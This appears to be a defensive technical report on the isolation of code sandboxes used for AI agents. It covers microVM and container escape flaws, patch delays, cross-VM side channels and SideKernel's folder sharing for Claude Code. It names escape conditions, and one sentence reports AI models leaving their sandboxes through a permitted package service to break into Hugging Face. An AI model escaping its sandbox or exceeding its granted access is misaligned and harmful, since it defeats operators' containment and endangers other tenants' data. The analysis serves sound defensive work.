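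The server had an AMD processor, 64 GB of memory and Ubuntu 24.04, and every sandbox ran with its default settings. Andronchik and Lokhmakov gathered six kinds of evidence: how much of a kernel the sandboxed code can reach, what it can learn about the host, which extra Linux protections an operator can add, which vulnerabilities the engines have had, how long fixes take to arrive, and whether developers continuously test the engines for new flaws. The first three come mainly from tests on the server, and the last three from public records up to late May 2026. They chose not to combine the results into one ranking, because operators worry about different things.

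The threat model, a category from the UK AI Security Institute's scheme, is a single operator who runs hostile code on servers the operator trusts. A company that hosts a spreadsheet assistant for its own staff fits this description, but Lambda does not, because unrelated customers share its servers. The tests did not cover access from one tenant to another, side channels, or attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes.

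### What the tests found

| Product | Boundary | Host details leaked, of 28 probes | System calls the filter permits | Risky kernel features reached, of 14 | Engine vulnerabilities in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Firecracker microVM | 0 | 55 | 7 | 2 |
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor microVM | 1 | Not counted | 12 | 2 |
| microsandbox | libkrun microVM | 0 | No filter | 11 | 0 |
| gVisor | Userspace kernel | 2 | 84 | 5 | 3 |
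| Daytona | runc container | 10 | No filter | 11 | 4 |

The vulnerability figures cover the 24 months to 20 May 2026. The Linux kernel, which all five products depend on, had about 3,500 vulnerabilities in that period.

For the leak test, a program in each sandbox read 28 pieces of system information, such as the processor's name and the list of disks, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared the results with the host's. Daytona exposed ten of the host's values, including its kernel version and disk serial numbers. A program could use a serial number to recognise the same server later. An attacker can also use the kernel version and the version of the processor's microcode (its built-in software) to work out which fixes the host lacks. A container has no kernel of its own, so a program inside it gets this information from the host's kernel.

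In a microVM, the guest kernel describes the virtual machine rather than the host. Arrakis revealed only the processor's name, which Cloud Hypervisor copies from the host unless the operator changes a setting. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and the server's model name through two files that the Sentry does not yet imitate properly.

All ten items describe the host and none contains a user's data, so a score of zero is no evidence that one user's data is safe from another tenant. Daytona's score is also slightly unstable, since one disk item did not count as a leak in an earlier run on the same server.

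Another test recorded which system calls each engine's host process made while a sandboxed Python program did data analysis. Firecracker made 13 different calls, the same number as when the sandbox only printed a line of text. gVisor's count rose from 33 to 41 and Daytona's from 57 to 62. This pattern is expected from the designs, because a guest kernel handles most of a program's requests itself.

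The filter column gives the upper limit on such calls, which matters once an attacker controls the host process. Firecracker's limit of 55 is more than double the 24 that Agache and colleagues reported in 2020, although the two counts may not cover the same threads. Cloud Hypervisor had a filter on 32 of its 33 threads, but the measuring tool could not read how many calls the filter allows. libkrun had no filter.

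### Risky features and the guest's own kernel

Arrakis appears to do worse than a container at restricting access to risky kernel features. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked which of 14 features a sandboxed program could reach, all of which attackers have used to gain administrator rights or leave a container. They include BPF, which lets a program load small programs into the kernel, and io_uring, a fast way to request many file operations at once.

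In Daytona, io_uring requests go to the host kernel, so a flaw there could give an attacker control of the whole server. In Arrakis they go to the guest kernel, and the same flaw would expose only one virtual machine. A microVM with twelve such features may therefore be much less dangerous than a container with eleven.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov point out that reaching a feature is not the same as exploiting it, but they sometimes confuse the guest kernel with the host kernel. They attribute E2B's low count to Firecracker's filter. That filter restricts the Firecracker process on the host and does not affect a program's requests to its guest kernel, so the permissions in E2B's guest image are a more likely cause. They also write that a microVM guest can send commands to the host's device drivers through device files, but those files belong to the guest kernel's drivers.

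One of the 14 features does involve the host. A program in an Arrakis sandbox can open the guest's KVM device, so it could probably start a virtual machine inside the virtual machine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov confirmed that the device answered three harmless queries, but they did not go on to create a machine. Nested virtualization makes the host's KVM run code that ordinary guests seldom use. It was unclear whether Arrakis's developers intended to allow nested virtualization, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov planned to notify them before publishing.

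### Protection around the engine

The study also covers seven Linux protections that an operator can put around an engine's host process, such as a system-call filter, a limit on the number of processes, and AppArmor, which restricts the files and operations available to a program. gVisor had four on by default, E2B two, Arrakis and Daytona one each, and microsandbox none. These counts overstate gVisor's advantage because its filter is part of its main barrier, whereas a filter around Firecracker is a second barrier behind the virtual machine.

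It is fairer to compare the products by the number of protections an operator cannot add without changing the source code. That number is zero for the three microVM products, one for gVisor and five for Daytona. Daytona starts every container in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off Docker's usual filter and AppArmor. Containers can run without privileged mode, so Daytona's results make containers in general look weaker than they are.

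For the microVM products, Andronchik and Lokhmakov mostly inferred from the source code which protections an operator could add. They did not turn on each protection to test whether the product still worked. Some may break the product by blocking the VMM's access to KVM, which it needs to run.

In the tests, E2B ran Firecracker with full administrator rights on the host, which the jailer normally removes. Anyone who installs E2B on their own server should therefore check whether it starts Firecracker with the confinement Amazon describes.

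### What the vulnerability counts leave out

Public databases give each known vulnerability a CVE number and usually a severity score out of 10. Products with similar numbers of entries can have very different kinds of flaws. All four runc flaws could let code out of the container. Three of them, published on the same day in November 2025, were mistakes in how runc prepares a container's filesystem, and similar mistakes had appeared in 2019 and 2023. Two of gVisor's three flaws leaked information about the host, and the third gave an attacker more power only inside the sandbox. Firecracker had two flaws, both of which could affect the host.

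The severity scores are also less exact than they look. CVE-2026-27211, a Cloud Hypervisor flaw that could expose host files, has a score of 7.2 in GitHub's database and 9.1 in the official CVE record. The two entries differ only on whether an attacker needs local access.

The counts also depend on how hard people look for flaws. libkrun has about 72,000 lines of code, compared with about 85,000 for Firecracker, so it would be surprising if libkrun had no flaws. But libkrun has 2,100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of interest, while Firecracker has 34,200. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore treat libkrun's zero as missing data and leave libkrun out of their ordering.

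KVM shows how much the number of known flaws can depend on how hard people look for them. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google started a reward programme for KVM flaws in 2024 because both Android and Google Cloud depend on KVM. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim later found a flaw that had been in the code for 16 years, and Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reports that the programme paid him $250,000.

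gVisor's developers have a habit that distorts the comparison in another way. They usually fix a flaw first and publish a CVE much later. For the four CVEs published since 2023, a release with the fix was available between 165 and 458 days earlier. Users who update often benefit from this, but a flaw that the developers fix without ever requesting a CVE number never appears in the count.

Which of the kernel's 3,500 vulnerabilities threaten a sandbox depends on the sandbox's design. A container is exposed to any that an ordinary program can trigger. An attacker in a microVM may be able to reach KVM, or the host code that carries the guest's network traffic, without breaking the VMM. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore understate the risk when they state that a host-kernel flaw leads to an escape from a microVM only if the VMM also has a flaw. Firecracker's count of two vulnerabilities also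 excludes flaws in KVM, which are included in the kernel's 3,500.

### The 2026 flaws in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor

The memory error in Firecracker's PCI code, CVE-2026-5747, has a severity score of 8.7. AWS announced it on 7 April 2026 and listed versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0 as affected. It could crash the Firecracker process and possibly let a guest administrator run code on the host. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix it. PCI support is optional, so machines that run without it should not be exposed.

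Three months earlier, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) had described a flaw in the jailer. A symbolic link (a file that points to another file) could make the jailer overwrite files elsewhere on the host. Its severity is 6.0, and Amazon released a corrected version the same day, according to Andronchik and Lokhmakov. They class it as an escape, which seems too strong because the jailer runs before the guest boots, so code in the guest would need some other way to place a link on the host.

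Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published exploit that used either flaw to take control of the host from a guest. Both flaws were errors in Firecracker's own programs, and a short list of permitted system calls doesn't prevent such errors.

Cloud Hypervisor's most serious flaw was in its virtual disk's code for asynchronous access, a speed improvement that Firecracker also offers. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45782* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. An attacker may be able to fill that memory with their own data. The project's advisory, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov quote, warns of a full escape from guest to host and rates the severity at 8.9. The flaw affected every version from 21.0 until the fixes in 51.2 and 52.0.

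The fixed versions came out on 14 May 2026. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) received the record on 9 June, according to its entry *CVE-2026-45782* (2026). An operator who relied on that database for warnings would have learned of the flaw 26 days after attackers could start studying the fix.

### Flaws in KVM and the host kernel

Several KVM flaws in 2026 came from nested virtualization. An ordinary guest's memory addresses go through two translations, and those of a virtual machine inside another need a third. KVM therefore merges two of the three into one table in software, a technique called shadow paging, and has to keep that table correct while the guest changes its own tables.

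OSV's *CVE-2026-46113* (2026), published on 28 May, reproduces the kernel developers' advisory on a use-after-free in this code and lists its severity as 8.8. A closely related error followed, which could crash the host or let a guest escape, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359*. This is the 16-year-old flaw that Kim called Januscape. According to Root.cz's *Januscape*, an attacker needs administrator rights in the guest and a host that allows nested virtualization, and the developers merged a fix on 19 June.

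Another flaw in shadow paging, Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561), followed in August. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64561* (2026) explains that KVM checked whether a table was still valid before a step that could invalidate it. Red Hat (2026) traces the underlying mistake to 2008, although it became dangerous only with a change in 2020. Kim also found this flaw, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that his exploit could run commands on the host as administrator. OSV's *CVE-2026-80726* (2026) records a further change on 3 September that makes KVM less likely to corrupt memory if similar errors exist elsewhere.

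The next flaw was in KVM's support for nested guests on AMD processors. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* reports that researchers used it to read about 127 GB of a DigitalOcean host's memory, which could include other customers' data. The kernel developers released fixed versions on 17 November. Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* advises operators who don't yet have a fixed kernel to turn off nested virtualization and restart the host.

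Most microVM services can turn off nested virtualization without losing anything, because their users do not need virtual machines inside their sandboxes. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* that most standard deployments never run the shadow-paging code. Arrakis, however, runs sandboxed code as the guest's administrator by default and gives it access to nested virtualization, so an Arrakis host with an old kernel could meet both conditions for Januscape. Andronchik and Lokhmakov finished their measurements before Kim published that flaw, and nobody in these sources tested it on Arrakis.

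KVM on ARM processors also had a flaw, CVE-2026-46316, which Kim published in June. It was in the virtual interrupt controller, the part of KVM that passes device signals to the guest. The Hacker News describes the disclosure as the first public demonstration of an escape from a guest to the host on that platform.

#### An escape through the network code

In August 2026, the cloud company Vercel offered up to $1 million in total to people who could break out of its sandbox. Each Vercel sandbox has its own Firecracker microVM, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*. The researcher Paulos Yibelo broke out. Early reports blamed KVM, but iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* places the flaw, CVE-2026-99999, in the host kernel's code for handling network packets from guests, which is outside both Firecracker and KVM.

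Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that Yibelo could read about 32 bytes of host memory per packet in tests on Vercel's production service. A later demonstration on Firecracker 1.16.1 ran code on the host as administrator. It did not use the jailer, which would have limited what the attacker could do with the Firecracker process. It is less clear how much the jailer would help against an attacker who can already change host memory.

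AWS said that Lambda, Fargate and its ordinary virtual machines were not affected. Other operators have to install a fixed host kernel and reboot, because no change inside the guest can help. Michael Tsirkin, who developed the fix, calls it an additional safeguard and plans a more thorough check of packets from guests.

This attack shows why the two Firecracker entries in the table are a poor measure of Firecracker's safety. The flaw had been in Linux since 2008, and although a Firecracker guest could exploit it, it would have counted against the kernel, not Firecracker.

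### Fixes that exist but have not arrived

Before a fix takes effect, the engine's developers must publish a new version, the product's developers must start using it, and the operator must install the update and restart the affected software. Andronchik and Lokhmakov use "pin" to mean the engine version that a product specifies. The developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc nearly always released a fix on the day they announced the flaw, so most of the delay came in the later steps.

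Self-hosted E2B pinned Firecracker build 1.14.1 by default. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that, as of 21 May 2026, this default had not changed for 399 days. A company that installed E2B that day with the defaults would have received a Firecracker without the fix for CVE-2026-5747, which Amazon had released 44 days earlier. E2B had published two newer builds in May, one of which corrected an error in restoring snapshots, but neither included the security fix.

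The 399 days may be an overestimate. Andronchik and Lokhmakov date the pinned build to April 2025, but Firecracker gained PCI support only in September 2025, and AWS lists 1.13.0 as the first version with the PCI flaw. A build of 1.14.1 is therefore unlikely to date from April 2025. The 44 days are more reliable, because they depend only on the date of the fix and the default in late May. The study shows that a fix was missing, but not whether anyone could have exploited the gap, because it does not establish whether E2B's set-up uses PCI. The version on E2B's hosted service is not public.

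Arrakis had kept the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, while its developers released 12 newer ones. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had fixed both flaws quickly, but Arrakis had lacked the fix for CVE-2026-27211 for 90 days and the fix for the disk flaw for a week.

The products with other pin policies did better. gVisor's users receive its latest release directly, and microsandbox updated libkrun every one to three months. Daytona had the weakest boundary of the five products, but its software was among the most current because its standard installation takes runc from Docker, whose version had all the relevant fixes. A copy of runc installed from Ubuntu's main package archive would have lacked the fixes for the three flaws of November 2025, because Ubuntu judged the changes too intrusive to add to its older version.

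Fixes to the host kernel come separately, from the Linux distribution, and require a reboot, so an operator who updates Firecracker promptly can still be waiting for a kernel fix. iTnews reports that Debian had a fix for Yibelo's flaw by the end of October, while Ubuntu and SUSE were still preparing theirs. On 25 November, TecAdmin listed a Debian 13 kernel that fixed the AMD flaw, but none yet for Debian 12 or Ubuntu.

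### Fuzzing

Developers can also look for flaws before anyone reports them by using a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs to other software and watches for crashes. If a good fuzzer has run for years, the easy flaws are probably gone, although subtler ones may remain.

gVisor was the only one of the five engines with a continuous public fuzzer. It runs syzkaller, a tool that generates sequences of system calls, and publishes the results on a dashboard. The Linux kernel has a similar service. runc takes part in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing programme for open-source projects, but with only two small tests, which cover user names and one data format.

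Cloud Hypervisor had 18 fuzz tests in its source code, including one for the virtual disk, but its automatic checks only compiled the tests and never ran them. The use-after-free of May 2026 was in the disk code, and a security researcher from the Qubes OS project found it by hand. Running the disk test might have revealed it earlier, although nobody has shown that it would. Andronchik and Lokhmakov suggest running all 18 tests every night.

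Firecracker's public code contained no fuzzer, only a build option that makes the program behave predictably so that an external fuzzer can test it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found neither a fuzzer nor such an option for libkrun. They think Amazon probably fuzzes Firecracker internally, but outsiders cannot check how often it does so or what it finds.

They also traced five flaws in Cloud Hypervisor and gVisor to the people who reported or fixed them, and found none credited to a fuzzer. Fuzzing may still be useful, because gVisor's developers may fix what the fuzzer finds without publishing a CVE. The published flaws would then mostly be the ones it missed.

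So none of the three microVM engines had a continuous public fuzzer. An operator who wants a microVM's separate guest kernel has to accept less public evidence of testing than there is for gVisor.

### Four questions instead of a ranking

Andronchik and Lokhmakov finish by judging each product on four questions.

| Product | Resists escape | Hides details of the host | Accepts extra protections | Receives fixes promptly |
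|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, self-hosted | With reservations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arrakis | With reservations | With reservations | Yes | No |
| microsandbox | With reservations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| gVisor | Yes | With reservations | With reservations | Yes |
| Daytona | No | No | No | Yes |

Counting the answers would put microsandbox first, the kind of conclusion the paper is meant to prevent. Its good mark for fixes means little while libkrun has no published flaws to fix, and microsandbox's resistance to escape is largely unknown.

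gVisor's "yes" for escape depends partly on the 24-month limit, because its one published escape dates from 2018. It also has a cost in compatibility. The Sentry does not support io_uring, for example, so a program that depends on it will fail in gVisor but may run in a microVM. For the spreadsheet assistant, an operator could test the usual data-analysis libraries in gVisor before deciding.

The escape verdicts for the microVM products predate Januscape, Zapscape and the network flaw. These flaws would not necessarily reverse the ranking, since gVisor and runc also depend on the host kernel, but they make the state of that kernel more important to the choice. An operator who chooses E2B or Arrakis should turn off nested virtualization, keep the host kernel current, and replace the default VMM version if it lacks a fix.

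Andronchik and Lokhmakov have announced a second part on how the products are set up, including their network controls, handling of passwords and keys, and the images used to start sandboxes.

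## What can leak between microVMs on a shared processor

Suppose Ana's and Ben's microVMs run on the same processor, and Ben is malicious. His microVM has its own guest kernel, and KVM gives it no access to Ana's memory. But some of the processor's circuits keep traces of the data that pass through them, and Ben may be able to work out some of Ana's data from those traces without escaping his microVM.

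### What the two machines share

A server processor has many cores that can each run programs independently. The host chooses which cores run Ana's and Ben's microVMs, and that determines which parts of the processor they share.

If Ana's and Ben's microVMs run on different cores, they may share only the last-level cache, which keeps recently used data for a group of cores. Each core also has its own smaller, faster caches, buffers that hold data on the way to and from memory, and a branch predictor, which guesses what a program will do next. If the two microVMs take turns on one core, each may run with these parts still in the state the other left them.

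They may also use one core at the same time. Many processors have simultaneous multithreading (SMT), in which a core runs two threads at once so that fewer of its circuits sit idle. Ben can then observe the shared parts while Ana's program is using them.

A cloud company can avoid most of this by giving each virtual machine its own cores for as long as it runs. Dedicated cores don't suit Lambda, which allocates more processor time than its servers have.

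### What timing can reveal

AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* illustrates a side channel with a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. The program never outputs the password and rejects every wrong guess, but a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail, so someone who measures the delay can find the letters one by one. For eight lowercase letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to 26⁸ (about 209 billion).

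Caches create similar differences, because a processor reads cached data faster than data in main memory. Ben may learn which parts of a shared cache Ana's program has used by timing his own reads. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite a study that used an even less direct side channel, the processor's clock frequency, to identify activity in sandboxes including Firecracker and gVisor.

Timing is more dangerous when combined with transient execution. To save time, a processor starts work before it knows whether the work is needed or allowed. For example, if a program checks that a row number is inside a table before reading the row, the processor may read the row before the check is complete. If the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the cache still holds a trace of the read, and an attacker can use timing to recover data from that trace.

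Spectre attacks mislead the branch predictor so that the victim's own code briefly reads a secret. In microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), the processor briefly gives one program data that another program left in a core's internal buffers. KVM controls which memory addresses a guest can reach, but MDS attacks bypass that control because they take data from the buffers without using the victim's addresses.

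### The 2023 tests of Firecracker

Amazon's threat model for Firecracker includes attacks that leak data between microVMs on a shared processor. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues, 2023) tested how much protection Firecracker itself provides against them.

The study covers two threat models. In the user-to-user model, a malicious customer attacks another customer's microVM while the two run at the same time or take turns on the processor. In the user-to-host model, the customer attacks Firecracker, KVM or the rest of the host kernel. The attacker controls the program but not the guest kernel, which is slightly less power than Amazon's design assumes an attacker has.

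The test server had an Intel Skylake processor with SMT and ran Linux 5.10. Weissman and colleagues ran existing demonstration programs directly on the server and inside Firecracker 1.0.0 and 1.4.0, the latest version in July 2023. The two versions gave the same results.

| Attack | Source of the leak | Result between microVMs |
|---|---|---|
| Medusa, a group of MDS attacks | Buffer that combines writes to memory | Turning off SMT alone stopped only one variant |
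| RIDL and related MDS attacks | Other internal buffers | Turning off SMT stopped most of them |
| Spectre-PHT | Guess about whether a program takes a branch | Leaked under the recommended protections, even with SMT off |
| Spectre-BTB | Guess about where a jump leads | Leaked with SMT on, but not with it off |
| Spectre-RSB | Guess about where a function returns | No leak under the recommended protections |

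One Medusa variant leaked between microVMs but not between ordinary programs on the same server. Weissman and colleagues think the likely cause is the way virtualization handles memory addresses. A Linux protection that clears the processor's buffers stopped the leak when it was active on the host. AWS's setup advice for Firecracker did not include this protection, but operators would usually have had it anyway because most Linux distributions turn it on by default.

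The Spectre-PHT leak is more worrying because turning off SMT did not help. The two microVMs only had to take turns on one core, which is normal on a crowded server. The Spectre-BTB leak may have come from a Linux bug that disabled one of the protections. Weissman and colleagues claim in their summary that this leak also survives with SMT off, but their detailed results contradict this.

The researchers kept older microcode on the processor because an update would have disabled a feature that some attacks needed. They also turned off the random placement of programs in memory for the Spectre tests between microVMs. Both choices made the attacks easier, so the tests are stronger evidence that Firecracker adds no protection of its own than that a fully updated server would leak.

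AWS accepted the first point, telling Weissman and colleagues that Firecracker protects against these attacks only when combined with microcode updates and secure host and guest operating systems. It planned to update its advice. AWS also said that additional protections kept its own services safe, a claim outsiders cannot easily check.

### VMScape and the way back to the VMM

Weissman and colleagues judged that the host kernel was probably safe from Spectre, because Linux takes special precautions when control passes between a guest and the kernel. In VMScape, an attack from ETH Zurich made public in 2025, the guest instead targets the VMM, which runs outside the kernel.

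Linux already protected ordinary programs from each other's branch predictions when a core switched between them. But a guest and its VMM belong to the same host process, so the VMM can start running after the guest without such a switch. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page, this made the existing protection insufficient, and a guest could influence the VMM's branch predictions.

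OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that the demonstration leaked 32 bytes a second from a QEMU host and obtained a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes. Reading even a 64-byte key takes only two seconds at that rate, so most of the 18 minutes must have been spent finding the key.

OODA Loop names AMD's Zen processors and older Intel ones as affected. The kernel developers' longer list covers AMD's Zen series, related Hygon processors, and Intel's Skylake, Cascade Lake, and Alder Lake and newer, with exceptions for some models.

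The demonstration did not target Firecracker, but Firecracker also runs outside the host kernel, so its operators need the same fix. An attacker might gain less from Firecracker because it is a small program that serves only one microVM. An ordinary program inside the guest might still use Firecracker to read data belonging to the guest kernel.

Linux now clears the branch predictor after a potentially malicious guest has run and before the VMM next runs. Linux skips this step when the kernel handles the guest's request without the VMM, which limits the slowdown. Servers with SMT also need a setting that separates the branch predictions of a core's two threads. Intel says in *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) that its existing mitigations are enough and that its engineers worked with Linux developers to apply them.

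Kaspersky, which sells security software, considers a real attack on modern servers unlikely, partly because AMD's SEV technology, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory, adds protection. That protection applies only if the processor supports SEV and the sandbox uses it.

### The return of L1 Terminal Fault

L1 Terminal Fault, or L1TF, has been known since 2018. On affected Intel processors, a certain kind of failed memory access skips the address translation that KVM controls. A guest can then briefly read data from elsewhere on the host if the data are in L1, the core's fastest cache.

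Cloud companies responded by clearing this cache before a guest runs and by keeping different customers off the same core. A guest could still read what the host had just loaded, but that data rarely included anything valuable.

*Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, describes a way around this defence called L1TF Reloaded. During transient execution, a piece of KVM code could read a memory location of the attacker's choice. This left the data in the cache without revealing them, so such code seemed harmless on its own. The attacker could then use L1TF to read the data from the cache. The host kernel normally has access to all the server's memory, so the attacker could reach other customers' data too.

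On Google Cloud, Hertogh and colleagues recovered a web server's private key from another virtual machine in 25 of 28 attempts. The successful attempts took 14.2 hours on average, but finding the starting point alone could take from half an hour to three days. The attack read about one byte a second. At that speed, roughly half the bytes were wrong on Google's servers, so the program had to check its results while it ran. Ten more attempts on a server with heavy background work all succeeded, taking 15.2 hours on average.

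The same method exposed only non-sensitive host data on AWS, because AWS keeps customers' memory out of the host kernel's address space. Saidi's *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* says that customers' guest data on the AWS Nitro system was not at risk.

L1TF affects Intel server processors of the Skylake generation and earlier, many of which are still in use. Hertogh and colleagues found that 4 of AWS's 10 general-purpose Intel machine types, and 4 of Google's 20, may run on affected processors.

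The researchers tested ordinary cloud virtual machines and their own server, but not Firecracker. Firecracker's small size probably would not have helped, because the vulnerable code was in KVM. The attacker needs administrator rights in the guest, which Fly.io's Sprites and Arrakis give by default.

Linux developers have accepted a patch for the code, and AWS and Google have installed it. Google also added address space isolation, which normally keeps sensitive data out of the part of memory that KVM can reach. The isolation matters because the patch removes only one piece of vulnerable code, which Google had missed when it tried to remove all such code from KVM in 2020.

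### Protections and their price

#### Keeping strangers off a core

Turning off SMT prevents two tenants from using a core at the same moment. Weissman and colleagues, citing research from 2002, say this can reduce the processor's computing power by up to 30%, though the loss on a modern server may differ. They report that Lambda has SMT turned off. Two tenants that take turns on a core can still leave traces for each other.

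Core scheduling keeps SMT on but lets only tenants that trust each other share a core. It reduces performance less than turning SMT off, but the host may still run on one thread while a guest runs on the other, and L1TF Reloaded exploited this. A stricter version makes the guest's thread wait whenever the host is running, which slows the server considerably.

#### Clearing the processor's state

The operator can also have the host clear caches, buffers and branch predictions whenever a core switches from one microVM to another. The slowdown grows with the number of switches, so it is greatest for services that run many short tasks on one server.

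Hertogh and colleagues show how this works together with the SMT settings. The table lists what a guest could still read through L1TF besides its own data.

| Clearing of the L1 cache | SMT on | Core scheduling | Strict core scheduling | SMT off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Host and other guests | Host and other guests | Host and other guests | Host and other guests |
| After some host operations | Host and other guests | Host | Some host data | Some host data |
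| Before every return to a guest | Host and other guests | Host | Nothing | Nothing |

AWS and Google both appeared to use core scheduling and to clear the cache only after some host operations. A leak of host data can also expose other guests' data if the host kernel has their memory mapped. Removing that memory from the kernel's address space adds little overhead, according to Hertogh and colleagues, but it leaves the host's own data exposed, and developers have to decide what counts as sensitive.

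#### Updating firmware and separating memory

Some protections depend on microcode, which the operator has to update. Updates can slow the processor or remove features, and they cannot always fix the underlying fault. Some Skylake processors continued to leak after an early MDS update because it filled the buffers with old data that could also be sensitive. Fully fixing L1TF requires either a newer processor or turning off the hardware support that speeds up memory translation for virtual machines, which would make them too slow for most services.

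Firecracker's advice also includes turning off memory deduplication (the merging of identical pages). The functions in the Aquifer tests would have needed little extra memory without it.

#### Renting the whole server

AWS sells dedicated hosts, which run only one customer's virtual machines at a time. This keeps out other companies' virtual machines, but the customer pays for the whole server even when much of it is idle. If that customer runs the spreadsheet assistant, its users Ana and Ben still have microVMs that share a processor. To isolate their microVMs from each other, the company would also need the other protections, or a server for each user.

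### Firecracker on rented or unpatched machines

AWS promises that most machines on EC2, its service for ordinary virtual machines, keep their own cores for as long as they run. Cheaper "burstable" machines may take turns on a core, but AWS says it clears the processor's state at each switch and never lets two customers use the core at the same time. Some EC2 machine sizes still share the last-level cache.

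These promises do not automatically cover microVMs on Lambda. In the same document, AWS praises Firecracker's small set of devices but does not say that each microVM gets its own cores. The promises also do not cover Firecracker in other companies' data centres, because the protections come from AWS's hardware, host software and scheduling.

Suppose a company runs the spreadsheet assistant on its own Skylake server, with SMT on and a host kernel from early 2025. The kernel lacks the fixes for VMScape and L1TF Reloaded, and installing the newest Firecracker would not add them. The company needs to update the kernel and microcode, restart the server, turn off SMT and memory deduplication, and check that the L1 cache is cleared on every return to a guest. Replacing the server instead would remove L1TF, but many newer processors still need the VMScape fix.

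The company has less control if it runs Firecracker inside a rented virtual machine. The provider chooses the processor, installs its microcode and decides who shares each core. It may also hide the processor's true model. Linux normally reports whether a machine has the VMScape fix, but it does not run this check inside a guest, so a reassuring report from inside the rented machine proves little about the physical server.

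The provider's protections can keep other customers' programs away from the rented machine, but they also don't separate the microVMs inside it, which share its cores. The company itself must separate Ana's session from Ben's, for example by giving each active session its own core. A 16-core machine could then run at most 16 sessions at once, and the host software would still need protection. Renting a physical server would give the company control over most of these settings, but the company would also have to keep them correct.

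### Laboratory demonstrations and real theft

None of these researchers stole a real customer's data. Weissman and colleagues used their own server. Hertogh and colleagues attacked production servers at Google and AWS, but they had permission, rented whole machines, and targeted only virtual machines they had created. According to both companies, shared servers use the same hardware and software, so the attack on Google would have worked there too. A real attacker would also have had to get onto the same server as a chosen victim, which Hertogh and colleagues did not test.

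Hertogh and colleagues knew of no earlier reports of realistic attacks of this kind on commercial clouds. Such attacks leave few traces, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has carried one out. AWS and Google did not detect the experiments with their monitoring systems, although the work lasted several months and Google had been watching for some L1TF attacks since 2018.

The speed of a leak limits what an attacker can take. Copying a 1 MB spreadsheet would take more than 11 days at one byte a second, and almost nine hours at VMScape's 32 bytes a second. Passwords and encryption keys are better targets because they are short and may give access to much more data.

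A time limit on sessions also helps, because it gives an attacker less time to work. The average attack on Google took longer than the eight hours that a Lambda MicroVM can last, although a lucky attacker could have finished in time. Operators can reduce the damage further by using access tokens that expire within minutes and by keeping long-lived keys off servers that run untrusted code.

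## What a sandboxed program may still reach

A program that already has a 1 MB spreadsheet and an internet connection can send the spreadsheet to a stranger in about a second, without attacking the virtual machine. Leaking the same file through a side channel might take hours or days. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 got out of their sandboxes through a package service they were allowed to use, not through the virtual machine boundary.

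SideKernel runs on a developer's Mac, and the code interpreter in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore runs in the cloud. Both run code in a microVM but give it access to some files and services outside the microVM, because the code could do little useful work without them.

### SideKernel and the project folder

Dimitrios Prasakis of the Georgia Institute of Technology built SideKernel to run Claude Code on macOS. He first surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 were using a sandbox and 35 had never used one. A third of the 68 worked in security, so he expects sandbox use to be lower among developers in general.

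Of the 33 people who had used a sandbox, eight complained about setting up their tools again, eight about networking and seven about sharing files. Fixing the networking and file-sharing complaints makes it easier for data to cross the sandbox boundary, which is a problem for a security tool. Prasakis decided to block access by default only where this would not hinder the user.

#### How the machine is built

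SideKernel's VMM is written in Swift and uses Apple's Virtualization framework, the part of macOS that runs virtual machines. The guest runs a small Linux kernel from the Kata Containers project with an Ubuntu filesystem. SideKernel identifies both by checksum, so it can detect an altered copy.

A small Rust program starts first in the guest. It connects the shared folder, watches for newly opened ports and exchanges messages with the VMM over a virtual socket, a direct channel between guest and host. A separate program on the Mac handles Claude's credentials.

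SideKernel creates a new microVM at each launch. If the user types "save", it keeps installed packages and changed settings in a personal image and uses that image for later sandboxes. A malicious package saved this way would also be in those sandboxes, much as it would remain on a Sprite's persistent disk.

#### Which files enter and how changes return

SideKernel automatically shares the folder in which the developer starts it. It uses VirtioFS, which gives a guest direct access to a host folder. Amazon removed this kind of sharing from Firecracker. Most users expect this access because Claude Code would have it anyway if the developer ran it directly on the Mac.

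The agent can access everything in the folder, including passwords in settings files and any customer data the developer uses for testing. A developer who started SideKernel in their home folder would share everything in it. SideKernel also copies Claude's skills, plugins and custom agents from the Mac into the sandbox.

To reach a file elsewhere on the Mac, the agent runs a command called sk-drop, and a macOS window asks the user to approve the request. Dragging a file into the Claude session has the same effect. The approval prevents the agent from quietly collecting files, as long as the user reads the request before approving it.

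The agent can read, edit or destroy anything in the shared folder, which *SideKernel* lists as an accepted risk. The agent's changes need no approval and take effect on the Mac immediately.

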